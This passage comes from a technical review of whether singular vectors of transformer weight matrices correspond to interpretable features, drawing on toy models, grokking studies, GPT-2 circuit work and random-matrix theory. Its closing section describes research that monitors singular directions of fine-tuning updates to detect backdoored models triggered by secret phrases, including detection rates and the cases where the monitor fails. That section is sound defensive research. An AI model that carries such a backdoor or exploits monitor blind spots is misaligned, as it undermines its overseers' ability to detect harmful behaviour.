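### What the design builds in

In these runs, T pairs each query feature with exactly one key feature, and each pair has a different target score. If the features in these pairs have length one and are perpendicular to all the others, the matrix

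Ω = Σ Tᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼᵀ

gives exactly the target scores, and this sum is already a singular value decomposition. The task therefore has a solution in which singular vectors match features. The experiment's contribution is to show that training finds this solution, and that it makes the features perpendicular without being told to.

With a different table of target scores, the singular vectors may not match individual features. Suppose feature 0 in the query should attend equally to features 1 and 2 in the key. If the features are perpendicular, the solution is proportional to w₀(w₁ + w₂)ᵀ. This rank-one matrix has a right singular vector halfway between the two key features, with a cosine of 0.71 with each. The SVD also could not separate two distinct pairs of features with equal target scores, because their singular values would be equal.

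The model also has enough dimensions for all the features that matter to the head to be perpendicular. In the larger run, there were 40 such features and 50 dimensions. A language model has many heads and MLP layers that share one residual stream, and each may need different features to be perpendicular.

The result is mixed evidence for the correction claim. Training writes each relation into Ω as a rank-one term, but the relation is between two features, such as "when the query contains feature 0, look for feature 1". A separate matrix stores the directions of the features. A singular term of Ω therefore doesn't encode a single concept, even when both its vectors match features perfectly.

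### Crowded features and overfull heads

In the crowding test with fixed features, the eight features in the chosen pairs started out perpendicular, and the other twelve filled the remaining two dimensions. Franco and colleagues then stretched all the features along one random direction, by a factor of up to about seven. The mean cosine stayed above 0.75 in this test.

This setup makes the 0.75 hard to interpret. In ten dimensions, a feature typically has a cosine of about 0.32 with a random direction, and a sevenfold stretch along that direction raises the cosine to 0.92. One singular vector close to the stretched direction would then match most of the features. These matches would count even if the vector's singular value were tiny, because the test uses each feature's largest cosine with any singular vector. For a head that responds to a single pair, the exact formula gives a cosine of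 only 0.43 between such a feature and the correct singular vector. Some of the high cosines may therefore come from the wrong singular vectors.

They also tested heads with too few dimensions for their task. With a head dimension of 5, Ω has at most five singular terms, and they gave the head between five and ten feature pairs to attend to. The pairs with the highest target scores still got a singular vector each, while the lowest-scoring pairs all shared the weakest one. With ten pairs, six would share the fifth singular vector. The head can't distinguish pairs that share a vector, so it may attend when the query feature comes from one pair and the key feature from another. The same pattern appeared with a head dimension of 10 and up to 20 pairs.

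If real heads behave this way, their strong singular vectors would be better candidates for features than their weak ones. But this prediction is for one head trained on a list of separate pairs, and a real head's task may not divide into such separate parts.

### Singular directions in modular arithmetic

In modular arithmetic experiments, researchers choose the task, and the network learns its own features during training. For example, a network might compute (a + b) mod 97, the remainder when a + b is divided by 97. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they answer new ones correctly, a delayed jump in accuracy known as grokking. Earlier work showed that transformers solve modular addition using sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies, so these waves can serve as known features.

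Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, compared the number of frequencies with the number of strong singular vectors in a one-layer transformer. About four frequencies held 90% of the power in the embedding. Each frequency has a sine and a cosine component, so together they take up about eight directions. Keeping only the top eight or so singular directions of the embedding preserved 99% of the test accuracy. Random subspaces of the same size preserved at most 12.5% across the matrices they tested.

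This is good evidence that the top singular vectors span the features, but it doesn't show that each vector matches a wave. Adding a constant to every number turns a sine into a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, and the task treats all numbers alike. The two waves should therefore have similar singular values, so the SVD may recover the plane they span without picking out a particular pair of directions in it.

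The result also depends on the network. A simpler network without attention, trained on squared error, needed 122 to 127 of 128 directions to keep its outputs within 10%, although 65 were at one point enough to keep its accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so the other outputs can change a lot without affecting it.

In the transformer, the effective rank of an MLP matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. This timing doesn't fit a simple account in which the model generalises because training adds a few low-rank terms. Limiting that matrix's rank from the start never made the model generalise earlier, on average, than a control with the same factorised form but no limit. Much of the low rank seems to come from removing the memorised solution.

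In this network, weight decay shrinks the initial random weights W₀ to 2% of their size by step 4,000, so the final matrix W contains almost none of them. But the weight update ΔW = W − W₀ still subtracts all of W₀, which has full rank. The features should therefore be easier to find in W than in ΔW.

### Comparing updates with gradients

*Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) examines whether weight updates or gradients better reveal the directions that matter for features. It uses a two-layer transformer trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², all mod 97.

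Xu wrote all the attention weights as one list of 131,072 numbers, stacked the last 20 updates (the changes in this list between saved checkpoints), and took the top three right singular vectors of the stack. Xu did the same with 20 gradients of the loss. Each singular vector is therefore a direction for changing all the attention weights at once. Unlike a singular vector of one weight or gradient matrix, it has no reading or writing direction in the residual stream, and its changes to individual matrices can have any rank.

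The features in this study come from *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), so they are not SAE features either. That paper proposes that features are directions among a network's "centroids" rather than its activations. A centroid summarises how the output responds to small changes in the input. Xu used a simplified version, the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the embedded input.

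To test a direction, Xu moved the attention weights a small distance along it and measured the average squared change in the centroids over 1,024 inputs. Dividing by the median for 20 random directions gives a ratio, where 1 means no better than random. The table shows the peak during training, averaged over the top three directions:

| Task | Updates (one seed) | Gradients (mean of three seeds) |
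|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9.0 | 220 |
| Subtraction | 3.5 | 191 |
| Multiplication | 3.5 | 215 |
| a² + b² | 3.6 | 121 |

In individual gradient runs, the ratio peaked between about 100 and 330. Because the measure squares the change, a ratio of 200 means the centroids moved about 14 times as far as for a random direction.

The contrast was sharper when one model learned all four tasks at once. The ratios for updates were 0.1 to 0.9, so these directions affected the centroids less than random ones did. When Xu computed a separate gradient for each task, the ratios reached 20 to 45 by the end of training.

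Updates differ from gradients because the optimiser, AdamW, carries over part of earlier gradients, rescales each weight's step separately, and applies weight decay. In the four-task model, the update also combines contributions from different tasks, which may point in different directions. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that gradients drive the top update directions before grokking and weight decay drives them afterwards. Looking for features only in ΔW could therefore miss directions that appear in the gradients.

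### Why the gradient result is nearly circular

The ratio was highest, at 648, when Xu used a single gradient instead of 20. It was 212 with 20 gradients and 140 with 40. Xu calls the single-gradient result "near-tautologically large" because the gradient and the centroids are built from the same derivatives of the network.

The problem appears in a linear network with one hidden layer. Let its score be a · (Bx), where B is a matrix with h rows. The centroid is Bᵀa, and the gradient of the loss with respect to B is a multiple of amᵀ, where m is a sum of inputs weighted by their errors. A step of length 1 along this gradient moves the centroid by ‖a‖, while a random step of the same length typically moves it by ‖a‖/√h. The ratio of the squared distances is therefore about h, or about 128 for a network with 128 hidden units, even if the inputs and labels are pure noise and the network has learned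 nothing.

Xu's ratios contain some information beyond this, because the ratio for a single gradient rose from 20 at the start of training to 643 after grokking, whereas in the simple network it stays at h. But a ratio of 200 is not evidence that a direction corresponds to a feature.

The per-task results have the same weakness, because each task's gradient and centroids also share derivatives. Testing one task's gradient directions on another task's centroids would help separate real structure from this built-in link. The failure of the updates in the four-task model is more informative, because it shows that a large, repeated change in the weights can have little effect on the measured features.

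### Three random directions

Xu also tested whether the chosen directions cause learning. In the cleaner version of the experiment, Xu restricted the gradient for the attention weights before passing it to AdamW and left the rest of the model to train normally. For addition, averaged over three seeds, the results were:

| Gradient available to attention | Step at which the model grokked |
|---|---|
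| All of it | 3,358 |
| All except the three chosen directions | 3,300 |
| All except three random directions | 3,358 |
| Only the three chosen directions | 1,525 |
| Only three random directions, redrawn at every step | 1,425 |

Removing the chosen directions did not hurt learning, so a direction can strongly affect the centroids without being needed for learning. Keeping only the chosen directions cut the number of steps from 3,358 to 1,525, but keeping only random ones sped up learning as much. Without this random control, the speedup would have looked like strong evidence that the chosen directions carried the features.

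Xu concludes that the speed-up depends on the number of directions, not on which ones they are. But the attention weights may not need to change much in this task. Three random directions out of 131,072 contain on average only 0.002% of an update's squared length. In another version of the experiment, Xu restricted the finished update instead of the gradient, so the random control left the attention weights almost frozen. The model still grokked at step 1,467, compared with 3,342 for normal training. In the version shown in the table, AdamW scales the small remaining gradient back up, so the attention weights change, but almost entirely in random directions.

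Other experiments show that direction can matter a great deal. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, trained networks to combine permutations of five objects. They used group theory, which generalises the sine and cosine waves of modular addition, to calculate before training which 16 of the 120 input dimensions the network should use. Restricting the embeddings and output weights to this subspace cut the median time to grok from 64,050 steps to 150. With a random subspace of the same size, the network could not even fit its training data.

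They also paused normal training at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings partway towards the correct subspace. This made the networks grok 2.4 times sooner, compared with 1.1 times for an equally large rotation towards a random subspace. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that partial interventions along the main directions of the weights' path delayed grokking, while random interventions of the same rank changed its timing by fewer than 50 steps.

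These results are consistent with Xu's. Jeong and colleagues fixed one subspace for the embeddings, where this network represents its inputs, while Xu used random directions that changed at every step and applied them only to attention. So whether a direction matters depends on which weights it belongs to.

Jeong and colleagues also tried the top 16 principal directions of a trained network. These gave 96.9% test accuracy, compared with 100% for the calculated subspace, because they left out some necessary directions. So they came close to the known features but did not fully recover them.

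### SAE features and singular directions in one network

The closest toy-model comparison between SAE features and singular directions is in Xu's *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), which uses the same kind of modular arithmetic transformer. After training, Xu fitted a TopK SAE with 512 features to the residual stream, moved the attention weights along each of the top three update directions, and listed the 20 SAE features that changed most. Xu measured the overlap between each pair of lists as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists.

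The average overlap for update directions ranged from 0.25 to 0.60 across tasks, compared with 0.30 to 0.83 for random directions, and it never exceeded the random average for the same task. Xu concludes that SAE features fail to capture the structure of the updates. But the overlap would also be low if each update direction changed its own separate set of features, so the test can rule out a large shared set of features but not a one-to-one match.

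Another measurement is clearer evidence against a one-to-one match. Moving the weights along a single update direction changed the residual stream in about 40 of its 128 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, while a correction that wrote one feature would change it along only one direction. But each update direction covers the attention matrices of both layers, so there could still be a one-to-one match within a single matrix.

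For addition, Xu did find a simple structure in the update directions by looking at which inputs they affected. The top three directions all had their strongest effects in a wave pattern of nearly the same frequency, 25 or 26, instead of each having its own. The strongest frequency held 16–40% of the power, compared with about 2% if power were spread evenly. For subtraction, the top directions were no more wave-like than weaker ones.

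Neither of Xu's studies measures the cosine between an SAE feature and a singular vector of a weight matrix. Bal's toy network would be well suited to this measurement because its true features are known and SAEs have already been trained on it. By the counting argument for a single matrix, at most 16 of the network's 22 features could have an absolute cosine of 0.9 or more with one of the matrix's eight singular vectors, unless some features lie within about 52 degrees of each other.

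The choice of SAE would strongly affect the result of such a test. Among Bal's TopK SAEs, one with 13 active features had a reconstruction error about 34 times lower than one with four. But it found only 11% of the true features, while the SAE with four found all of them. If the singular vectors failed to match the features of the SAE with 13, we would therefore learn little about the singular vectors.

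Franco and colleagues' model would allow a fuller test, since its head is known to align with the true features. Their default setting makes each feature active on about half of all tokens, which is far too often for a normal SAE. If each feature were active on 5–10% of tokens, a token would contain only one or two of the 20 features on average, and the head should still align. One could train an SAE on those tokens and compare it with both the singular vectors and the true features.

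## What pretrained weight matrices show

The features of a pretrained language model aren't known, so researchers can't compare them with the singular vectors of its weight matrices. They have instead tested whether people can interpret the singular vectors, whether removing them changes the model's behaviour, and whether a few of them can explain what an attention head attends to.

### Reading singular vectors as words

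The unembedding matrix normally scores the vocabulary from the final residual stream, but it works on any vector with the same number of dimensions, so researchers can multiply it by a singular vector and list the words with the highest scores. They began doing this in 2022, mostly with GPT-2 Medium. They decomposed the MLP matrices and the OV matrix of each attention head. The OV matrix is the product of the head's value and output weights, and it determines what the head writes when it attends to a token.

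Many of the word lists had an obvious theme. For one singular vector in a late attention head, the words at one end of the list were about fire and those at the other end were about ice. GPT-3 labelled the first 30 singular vectors of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2 and found a common theme in roughly 70–80% of them, although it tended to report themes where there were none. Subtracting the rank-one term for fire from its matrix made the model less likely to predict "fire" where it was the natural next word. Subtracting other terms had less effect, and a single subtraction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

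Critics objected that singular values in these matrices can be nearly equal, which makes the individual singular vectors unstable. In one OV matrix, almost all the singular values were close to either 10 or zero. The lists could be readable even if the vectors are unstable, because the outputs of many heads relate to one broad subject, such as organisations or places, and any direction in such a head's output space might give a list with a theme. Random matrices gave lists with no themes, but a better control would be to rotate the singular vectors within the head's output space and label them again.

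A word list also shows only what a direction would do if it reached the output unchanged. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested how well such a list predicts the real effect in Gemma-2-2B. They added a direction to the residual stream, recorded how every word's score changed, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the unembedding matrix. They used singular vectors of blocks of columns from each matrix rather than of the whole matrix, but the test would work for any direction.

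| Layers | Rank correlation, MLP directions | Rank correlation, attention directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Word lists are therefore a good guide to the last layer's output but nearly useless for the first few MLP layers, because later layers transform the output of those early layers.

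The 2022 readings were much less successful with QK matrices. These matrices could still have meaningful singular vectors, since a head may match tokens by position or grammatical role, which no list of words would show. Most later work on attention heads has instead started from a task and looked for the singular vectors that matter for it.

### Signals between attention heads

Studies usually test GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Anna and Tom left, Tom handed the keys to", the model should predict "Anna". Earlier research identified the attention heads responsible. Name mover heads copy a name from the text to the output, and inhibition heads stop them from copying the name that occurs twice.

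Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the signals between these heads in the weights. They started from an existing measure of how strongly one matrix, W₂, reads what another, W₁, writes:

composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖),

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For whole heads, the score was mostly noise, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then replaced W₁ with a single term of its SVD. If this term writes along the unit vector w, the score simplifies to ‖wᵀW₂‖ / ‖W₂‖, which measures how strongly the later head reads along w, whatever the term's singular value.

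This made the signals much clearer. One of the 64 terms in an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the head's average when paired with the QK matrix of a name mover head. The other inhibition heads and an earlier head that detects repeated words also had one or two dominant terms. Merullo and colleagues found no such pattern in a third case, where the later head uses the signal in its keys.

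They then removed the highest-scoring term from one inhibition head at a time. The inhibition score is the name mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one, and each removal usually reduced it by 7–14%. The effect is modest, but several heads do the same job, and each removal left the others intact.

A stronger test swapped the signals along these directions between two nearly identical prompts with different answers. On average, this removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the original answer, and it switched the answer in 35% of cases. Other researchers had found a direction by optimising directly for this effect, and it removed 111.5% of the preference and switched 45.1% of the answers. Merullo and colleagues did nearly as well with directions taken from the weights alone, although they knew from earlier work which heads to examine. Their result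 is some of the best evidence that singular vectors can be directions the model uses.

The signal's meaning supports the hypothesis less. Increasing or decreasing a single inhibition term made the name mover head attend less to either the first or the second name, whatever the names were. The direction therefore has a clear meaning, but that meaning is a position in the text, and each sign stands for a different position, so an SAE might use two features for it.

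Concepts match individual singular vectors even less closely when there are more than two items, because a position such as "fourth in the list" corresponds to a region of a shared space. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, followed by the same list in a different order with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. Changing a single inhibition term could direct attention only to the first or last object. With three terms, each object in the list had its own wedge-shaped region of a three-dimensional space. These regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects. Moving the signal to the correct region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects, so the regions affect the model's answers.

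Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, also studied IOI in GPT-2 Small. They report that the signals sent between heads are very often concentrated in a few singular vectors of the attention matrices. This let them separate the signals from the rest of the residual stream and trace those signals from head to head, including along redundant paths that earlier studies had missed.

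### Which singular directions a task needs

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, searched the whole of GPT-2 Small for the singular directions that a task needs. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head and both matrices of every MLP layer. Each singular term received a mask value m between 0 and 1, and they trained these values, with the model's weights frozen, to minimise

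KL(original output ‖ masked output) + λ Σ m.

The first part, the KL divergence, measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original's. The second pushes the mask values towards zero. The three tasks were predicting a pronoun of the right gender, continuing a text with a number greater than an earlier one, and indirect object identification (IOI).

| Task | Singular directions masked out | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and original | Exact match |
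|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gender pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |

The masked model did well on pronouns, slightly less well on IOI, and poorly on exact matches in the greater-than task.

In the OV and MLP matrices, masking a singular direction replaces its signal with the one from a second prompt, which has a small change that makes a different answer correct. The result therefore shows that a few directions carry the difference between the two prompts, while the rest still supply everything the prompts share. It doesn't show that the model can do these tasks with only 3–9% of its singular directions. Masking removes a direction entirely only in the QK matrices.

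Keeping the singular directions chosen by the trained masks gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping random ones or those with the largest singular values. So the choice of directions matters, and choosing them by singular value works poorly. But these baselines don't test whether singular vectors are better units than other sets of orthogonal directions. Training the same masks on randomly rotated directions would test that.

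Ahmad and colleagues also examined individual directions in one name mover head:

- The first direction is strongly active on the first token of a text, whatever that token is.
- The seventh separates names, with an average activity of +3.52, from action words such as "went", with an average of −4.44.
- The 28th is active on names, especially at first mention. In one prompt, the first "Kevin" scored 5.22 and the second 2.07.

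These interpretations come from IOI prompts, which contain few kinds of words. A direction that separates names from verbs in these prompts could respond to many other things in ordinary text, so the examples do not show that the directions are monosemantic. Even within the task, the seventh direction has two meanings, one for each sign.

The causal evidence is better for gender pronouns. Ahmad and colleagues found directions that raise the scores of "he" and "she", and changing the activity along them flipped the model's prediction every time. Clear effects on particular words are less surprising for directions close to the output. The researchers acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions are the model's causal units.

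### Sparse attention in Pythia and GPT-2

Franco and colleagues tested for sparsity without relying on interpretations of directions. They checked whether a few singular terms supply most of a head's relative attention at 130 points in the training of Pythia-160M, using 12 heads from a known IOI circuit and a single prompt.

On average, the contributions became sparser during training, but not when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors, so the singular values alone don't explain the change. The effect was much weaker in some heads. The researchers suggest that more features may matter to those heads. That explanation would be consistent with alignment, but it also makes the prediction harder to disprove.

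The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. For such a term to contribute that much, the token vectors must have unusually large components along its singular vectors. This is a problem for any method that treats a head's top few singular vectors as a list of its features. In the toy models, by contrast, the feature pairs with the highest target scores had the largest singular values. But all features in those models had the same range of strengths, while a language model may represent some features much more strongly than others.

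Franco and colleagues also counted the terms needed to reach the full relative attention. In Pythia, the count fell during training and was typically between one and four for these heads. The average count over 128 IOI prompts with different names, objects and sentence patterns was also small for most of the heads they examined in GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 and Pythia encode position differently, so the result doesn't depend on one particular method of encoding position.

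Low counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because noise can also produce them. Suppose a head's 64 contributions are pure noise, each the product of two independent standard normal numbers. When their total is positive, it is typically about 5.4, and the three largest contributions are typically enough to reach it, giving a count of three. Chance is a less likely explanation when a head attends very strongly to one token, because a larger total would take more random terms to reach. Repeating the count with rotated singular vectors would show how much of the result is due to chance.

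In image models, the strongest singular terms may matter more. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that in a vision transformer trained on labelled images, a few of the top singular terms supply most of the interaction between queries and keys. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) measures the cosine similarity between the two vectors of each singular term in the QK matrices of vision transformers. A cosine near 1 means a token attends to others like itself, and a cosine near 0 means it attends to something different. The average cosine, weighted by singular value, was high in early layers and generally lower in later ones. In some models it fell to about zero in the middle layers.

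Pan and colleagues also projected image patches onto the singular vectors and coloured each patch by its projection. The two vectors of a singular term often highlighted related objects, different parts of one object, or an object and its background. This fits the toy models, in which each singular term of a QK matrix represents a relation between two features. The pictures are only weak evidence that each vector has a single meaning, because a direction that highlights one object in a few images could still respond to other things in other images.

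All this evidence for alignment in attention heads is indirect, because none of these studies matched an SAE feature to a singular vector. Sparse contributions show that the tokens have a special relation to the singular vectors, but not what the vectors represent. Franco and colleagues treat direct examination of features in real models as outside the scope of their work.

### MLP layers

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) apply the SVD to the MLP layers of the GPT-2 family. They call each singular term a detector-effector unit, because one vector detects a pattern in the input and the other writes the result. They identify the main pathways by measuring how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction, which takes orders of magnitude less computation than methods that train a separate network, such as SAEs.

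Xue and Andrzejak argue that their units also avoid the errors an SAE introduces, because the units come directly from the weights. That is true, but any matrix, even a random one, equals the sum of its singular terms, so an exact decomposition is not evidence that the terms are meaningful.

Another difficulty is the non-linearity between the two matrices of an MLP layer. A singular term of the first matrix writes to neurons and a singular term of the second reads from them, so neither alone describes how the layer turns one concept into another.

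A seemingly negative result comes from Manvi and Tajreen, who measured how much of a layer's output lies along singular vectors in Gemma-2-2B. For each vector, they computed the average share of the output's squared length that lies along it, minus the share for a random direction. They compared singular vectors of the whole output matrix with singular vectors of blocks of its columns, using the same number of vectors for both:

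| Layer | MLP, blocks | MLP, whole matrix | Attention, blocks | Attention, whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.192 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.346 | 0.097 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.202 | 0.090 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.383 | 0.102 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.146 | 0.055 |

Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD of the whole matrix does not summarise its structure well, but their comparison unfairly favours the block vectors. The whole matrix's singular vectors are orthogonal, so their shares add up to at most 1, and the average for n vectors is at most 1/n. Vectors from different blocks can point in nearly the same direction, so their shares can include the same part of the output many times. The default settings use 8 vectors for attention and 36 for the MLP, which limits the whole-matrix averages to 0.125 and 0.028. In layer 18, the shares of the attention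 block vectors add up to 8 × 0.383, or about 3.1, so these vectors must overlap heavily.

Taken together, however, the singular vectors largely capture where these layers write. In layer 18, the 8 attention vectors cover about 82% of the output's squared length (8 × 0.102), and the 36 MLP vectors cover about 58%. Those are large shares for so few of the stream's 2,304 dimensions.

This still doesn't make the vectors features. The measure doesn't subtract the layer's average output, so a direction the layer writes on every token could account for much of the total. Manvi and Tajreen did not label any of their directions, and they say their method does not replace SAEs for finding concepts.

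### Comparisons with SAE features

Few studies directly compare SAE features with the singular vectors of pretrained weights. In the clearest comparison, Sun and colleagues found that a small number of features, most of them frequently active, lay partly in the span of the last ten singular directions of Gemma-2-2B's unembedding matrix.

These features fit the hypothesis only partly. Some of them affect how certain the model is about its next word, which fits their position where the unembedding matrix has little direct effect. But a feature for certainty is very different from a feature for bridges or base64. The comparison also used the space spanned by ten singular vectors, so it doesn't show that any feature matches a particular one. The matrix has 2,304 singular directions on that side, so a comparison with ten of them gives little evidence about how many features match the others.

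Attention heads would allow a more detailed comparison. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* lists three earlier projects that explain attention scores through pairs of SAE features, along with others that use the SVD. Let Ω be a head's QK matrix, and let dᵢ be the SAE's decoder directions. Ignoring the SAE's offset and errors, the score for tokens x and y is

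xᵀΩy = Σᵢⱼ fᵢ(x) fⱼ(y) (dᵢᵀΩdⱼ).

The number dᵢᵀΩdⱼ is how much feature i in one token and feature j in the other together add to the score when both have an activity of 1. If feature i matched the left singular vector u_k exactly, this number would be σ_k(v_k · dⱼ), so feature i would interact only with features that have a component along v_k. Strong interactions with features in many unrelated directions would therefore rule out an exact match. The SAE-based projects already compute interactions of this kind, so researchers could check them against the SVD without training anything new.

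*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses covariances between queries and keys to find low-rank parts of the space in which they interact. It does not use SAE features or the SVD of the weights. In language models, this method gave interpretable subspaces for semantic categories and for binding (tracking what belongs with what). Interpretable low-rank structure in attention can therefore be found without the singular vectors of the weights. Some of these concepts may also need a subspace of several dimensions, which a single singular vector cannot represent.

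### The rival explanation from random matrix theory

Singular vectors may stand out because they follow the directions in which activations vary most, and not because they match concepts. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, provide the best evidence for this. They started from the fact that the singular values of a large random matrix fall within a predictable range. For an m × n matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of s, with m no larger than n, the range is

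s√n (1 − √(m/n)) to s√n (1 + √(m/n)).

If a large matrix has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values fall within a predictable range. Where n is the length of the longer side, the range is 0 to 2s√n for a square matrix and 0.5s√n to 1.5s√n for a matrix four times as long as it is wide. Model weights start out random, so singular values outside the range are a sign of learning. In a square matrix, only large singular values can fall outside it, because the lower limit is 0. In other matrices, training can also push singular values below the lower limit, so an unusually small one may be as much a product of learning as an unusually large one.

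Staats and colleagues examined BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. For each right singular vector of a weight matrix, they computed the largest cosine similarity with any principal direction of the layer's input activations. The principal directions are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, and the activations vary most along the top ones.

In the first matrix of a late BERT MLP layer, singular vectors whose singular values fell above or below the random range had cosines above 0.5 with a principal direction, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance in 768 dimensions. The overlap was much smaller for singular values inside the random range. The query matrix in a middle layer of Llama had a few large outlying singular values, whose vectors also overlapped with principal directions, while the attention output matrix in the same layer had neither outliers nor overlap. The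 pattern was similar for most matrices, though not all.

In Pythia, the overlap for large singular values appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, but the overlap for the smallest singular values in the MLP matrices developed only later.

The model's performance depends on these outliers. Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time from all matrices of the same type. Removing the largest 10% always did the most damage. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest 10% did more damage than removing some of the middle groups, which contradicts the usual assumption that small singular values are noise.

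Removing the smallest singular values from a BERT model's weight matrices before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions barely changed its final accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply.

The theory of gradients suggests an overlap with principal directions. But principal directions don't have to be monosemantic, since they can mix overlapping features as singular vectors can. They also mostly differ from SAE features in practice, since Peng and colleagues found that SAE directions recur across datasets much more often than principal components do.

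This explanation could account for many of the results from attention heads:

- Removing a singular vector would change behaviour because a large part of the activation lies along it.
- Rotating the singular vectors would make attention less sparse because it would move them away from the principal directions.
- Terms with small singular values could contribute a lot because the tokens vary strongly along their singular vectors.

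High variance is a less convincing explanation for the inhibition signals that Merullo and colleagues found. One term out of 64 stood out because a particular later head reads its direction, and changing that term controlled which name the head avoided. High variance alone would not explain such a specific function.

The two explanations can also both be true. A cosine of 0.5 puts only a quarter of a singular vector's squared length along the principal direction, so most of the vector is unexplained. And if one feature is much stronger than the others and perpendicular to them, it will be a principal direction itself. Franco and colleagues accept that some singular vectors in real models may follow directions that many features crowd around, but they argue that this is unlikely for many singular vectors because others have found readable meanings for them. That argument is weak, because a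 crowded direction could have a readable meaning too. If related features such as "doctor", "hospital" and "surgery" crowd around one direction, its word list would have an obvious medical theme, although the direction matches none of the three.

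## What fine-tuning updates and training gradients show

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task or a style of answering. Developers often publish the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so anyone can compute the weight update ΔW. If training adds concepts to a model as rank corrections, those corrections should be easiest to find in ΔW.

### Detecting new behaviour from ΔW

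Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the singular vectors of ΔW to detect behaviour that fine-tuning added to a model, without access to the training data. In each layer, they take the two matrices that write to the residual stream (the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix) and keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each one's ΔW. These are the directions in which fine-tuning most changed the layer's output. For a model with 32 layers, this gives 1,280 directions.

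While the model processes ordinary text, a monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations. It then flags any input that falls outside one of these ranges. False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If the nth input comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, its chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction is at most 2/n. With 1,280 directions, the chance of a false alarm on the millionth input is therefore at most about 0.26%.

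The main test used models with backdoors. Such a model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase, in which case it complies. The table shows how often the monitor had flagged a triggered prompt by the end of the model's answer:

| Fine-tuning method | Triggered cases flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four backdoors | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
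| LoRA, a fifth backdoor | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| All weights, three backdoors | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The fifth backdoor's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary chats, and the monitor did much better in a rerun with other trigger words. Results were more mixed for models that developers had trained to forget a subject or to break down on harmful content. The monitor flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of harmful requests in another, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and hacking in a third.

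In a backdoored model, the twelfth singular vector of the update to layer 4's attention output matrix comes close to what the correction claim predicts. It cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis of the activations also separated them, but failed when only 10 of the prompts contained the trigger.

The detection rates are weaker evidence for the claim. An alarm requires only one of more than a thousand directions to leave its range, and it doesn't show what that direction represents. A trigger might also make the activations so unusual that monitoring many random directions would detect it. Monitoring the same number of random directions would show how much the singular vectors contribute to detection.

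Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights themselves, which would remove the need for the original model. The results for the five models with poisoned feedback were very uneven:

| Model | Triggered prompts flagged using ΔW | Triggered prompts flagged using W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

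The false positive rate was below 2% with ΔW but about 10% with W, so for models 1 and 4 using W was no better than flagging prompts at random. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the random initial weights caused the worse results with W. This would fit the theory of spikes, in which a correction that is too weak relative to the random part of a matrix doesn't show up in the matrix's SVD.

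### What the directions represent

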